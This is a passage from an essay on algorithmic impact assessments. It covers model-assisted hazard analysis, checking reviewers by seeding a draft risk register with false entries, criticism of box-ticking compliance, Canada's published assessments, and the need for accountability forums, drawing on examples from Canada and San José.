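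None of these studies compared the suggestions with harm that later occurred, so nobody knows what share of the real hazards the tools missed. They also didn't measure how often users accepted wrong suggestions. In a 2023 experiment with STPA, Yi Qi and colleagues found ChatGPT too unreliable to use alone on an emergency braking system and an electricity management system, though with careful human guidance it could do better than human experts. Today's models are far stronger than those in these experiments and would probably produce better lists. But the simulated stakeholders in the 2026 experiment helped only with knock-on effects, and even a stronger model needs somebody to supply local facts, such as that a particular hospital has one doctor on duty at night.

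A provider can test its reliance on such a tool by adding ten plausible but false entries to a draft register and counting how many the reviewer removes. If the reviewer removes only four, most of the model's own errors are probably also getting through, although ten entries are too few for a precise estimate (the 95 per cent interval for the removal rate runs from 17 to 69 per cent). The team should also write its own list before seeing the model's, for the same reason it should write one before opening a catalogue.

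### The charge of box-ticking

Critics say that compulsory assessments become paperwork that organisations complete to satisfy a rule, and there is good evidence for this. The copied model cards and the declarations from Ontario's suppliers are examples, and older kinds of assessment have had the same problem. A review of research in the Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments* suggests that public bodies often do minimal impact assessments and fail to achieve their aims. Many start too late to consider alternatives. The form itself can make minimal compliance easy. One student who completed the Canadian questionnaire noticed that it asked whether a procedure existed but accepted any in-house procedure, without specifying what the procedure should contain.

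The usual reply is that even a weak record gives other people something to challenge. Canadian immigration lawyer William Tao has criticised his country's assessments but also uses them. When the immigration department assessed a system that sorts applications for a youth work programme, it published an additional analysis by gender and age. Lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the system categorises applicants. Kaye reports that these assessments are Tao's main public source on the systems that affect his clients, and without them he would not know which questions to ask.

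But a reader who finds a fault must also be able to do something about it. The study of Canada's register warns of "visibility without contestability", since the entries contain a lot about technical functions and little about staff training, discretion or uncertainty. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) argues that an assessment creates accountability only if there is a forum to which the organisation must answer. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Kozlowska, 2021), a summary of that paper, stresses that the forum must be able to compel changes. A court, a regulator or a large customer such as the Dutch government can do this, but a rejected applicant who can only read the published entry usually cannot.

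The timing and format of an assessment also matter. In San José, California, the city's privacy office and the research institute Data & Society worked on a process that would let community groups respond to a pilot in which cameras detected potholes, but also tents and vehicles that people lived in. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes the aim as letting those groups help decide the pilot's scope. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) condenses an assessment into a short visual summary. In its study, 235 people, including members of the public, each wrote an email for or against a proposed AI system, using either the card or the full report. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails.

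The reply to the critics therefore holds for records that contain a checkable claim. For example, a lawyer can use the statement "The tool shortlisted 12 per cent of women and 18 per cent of men" to start a case, even if the provider recorded those figures only because a form required them. A statement such as "We have considered the risk of bias" gives the lawyer no evidence to use.
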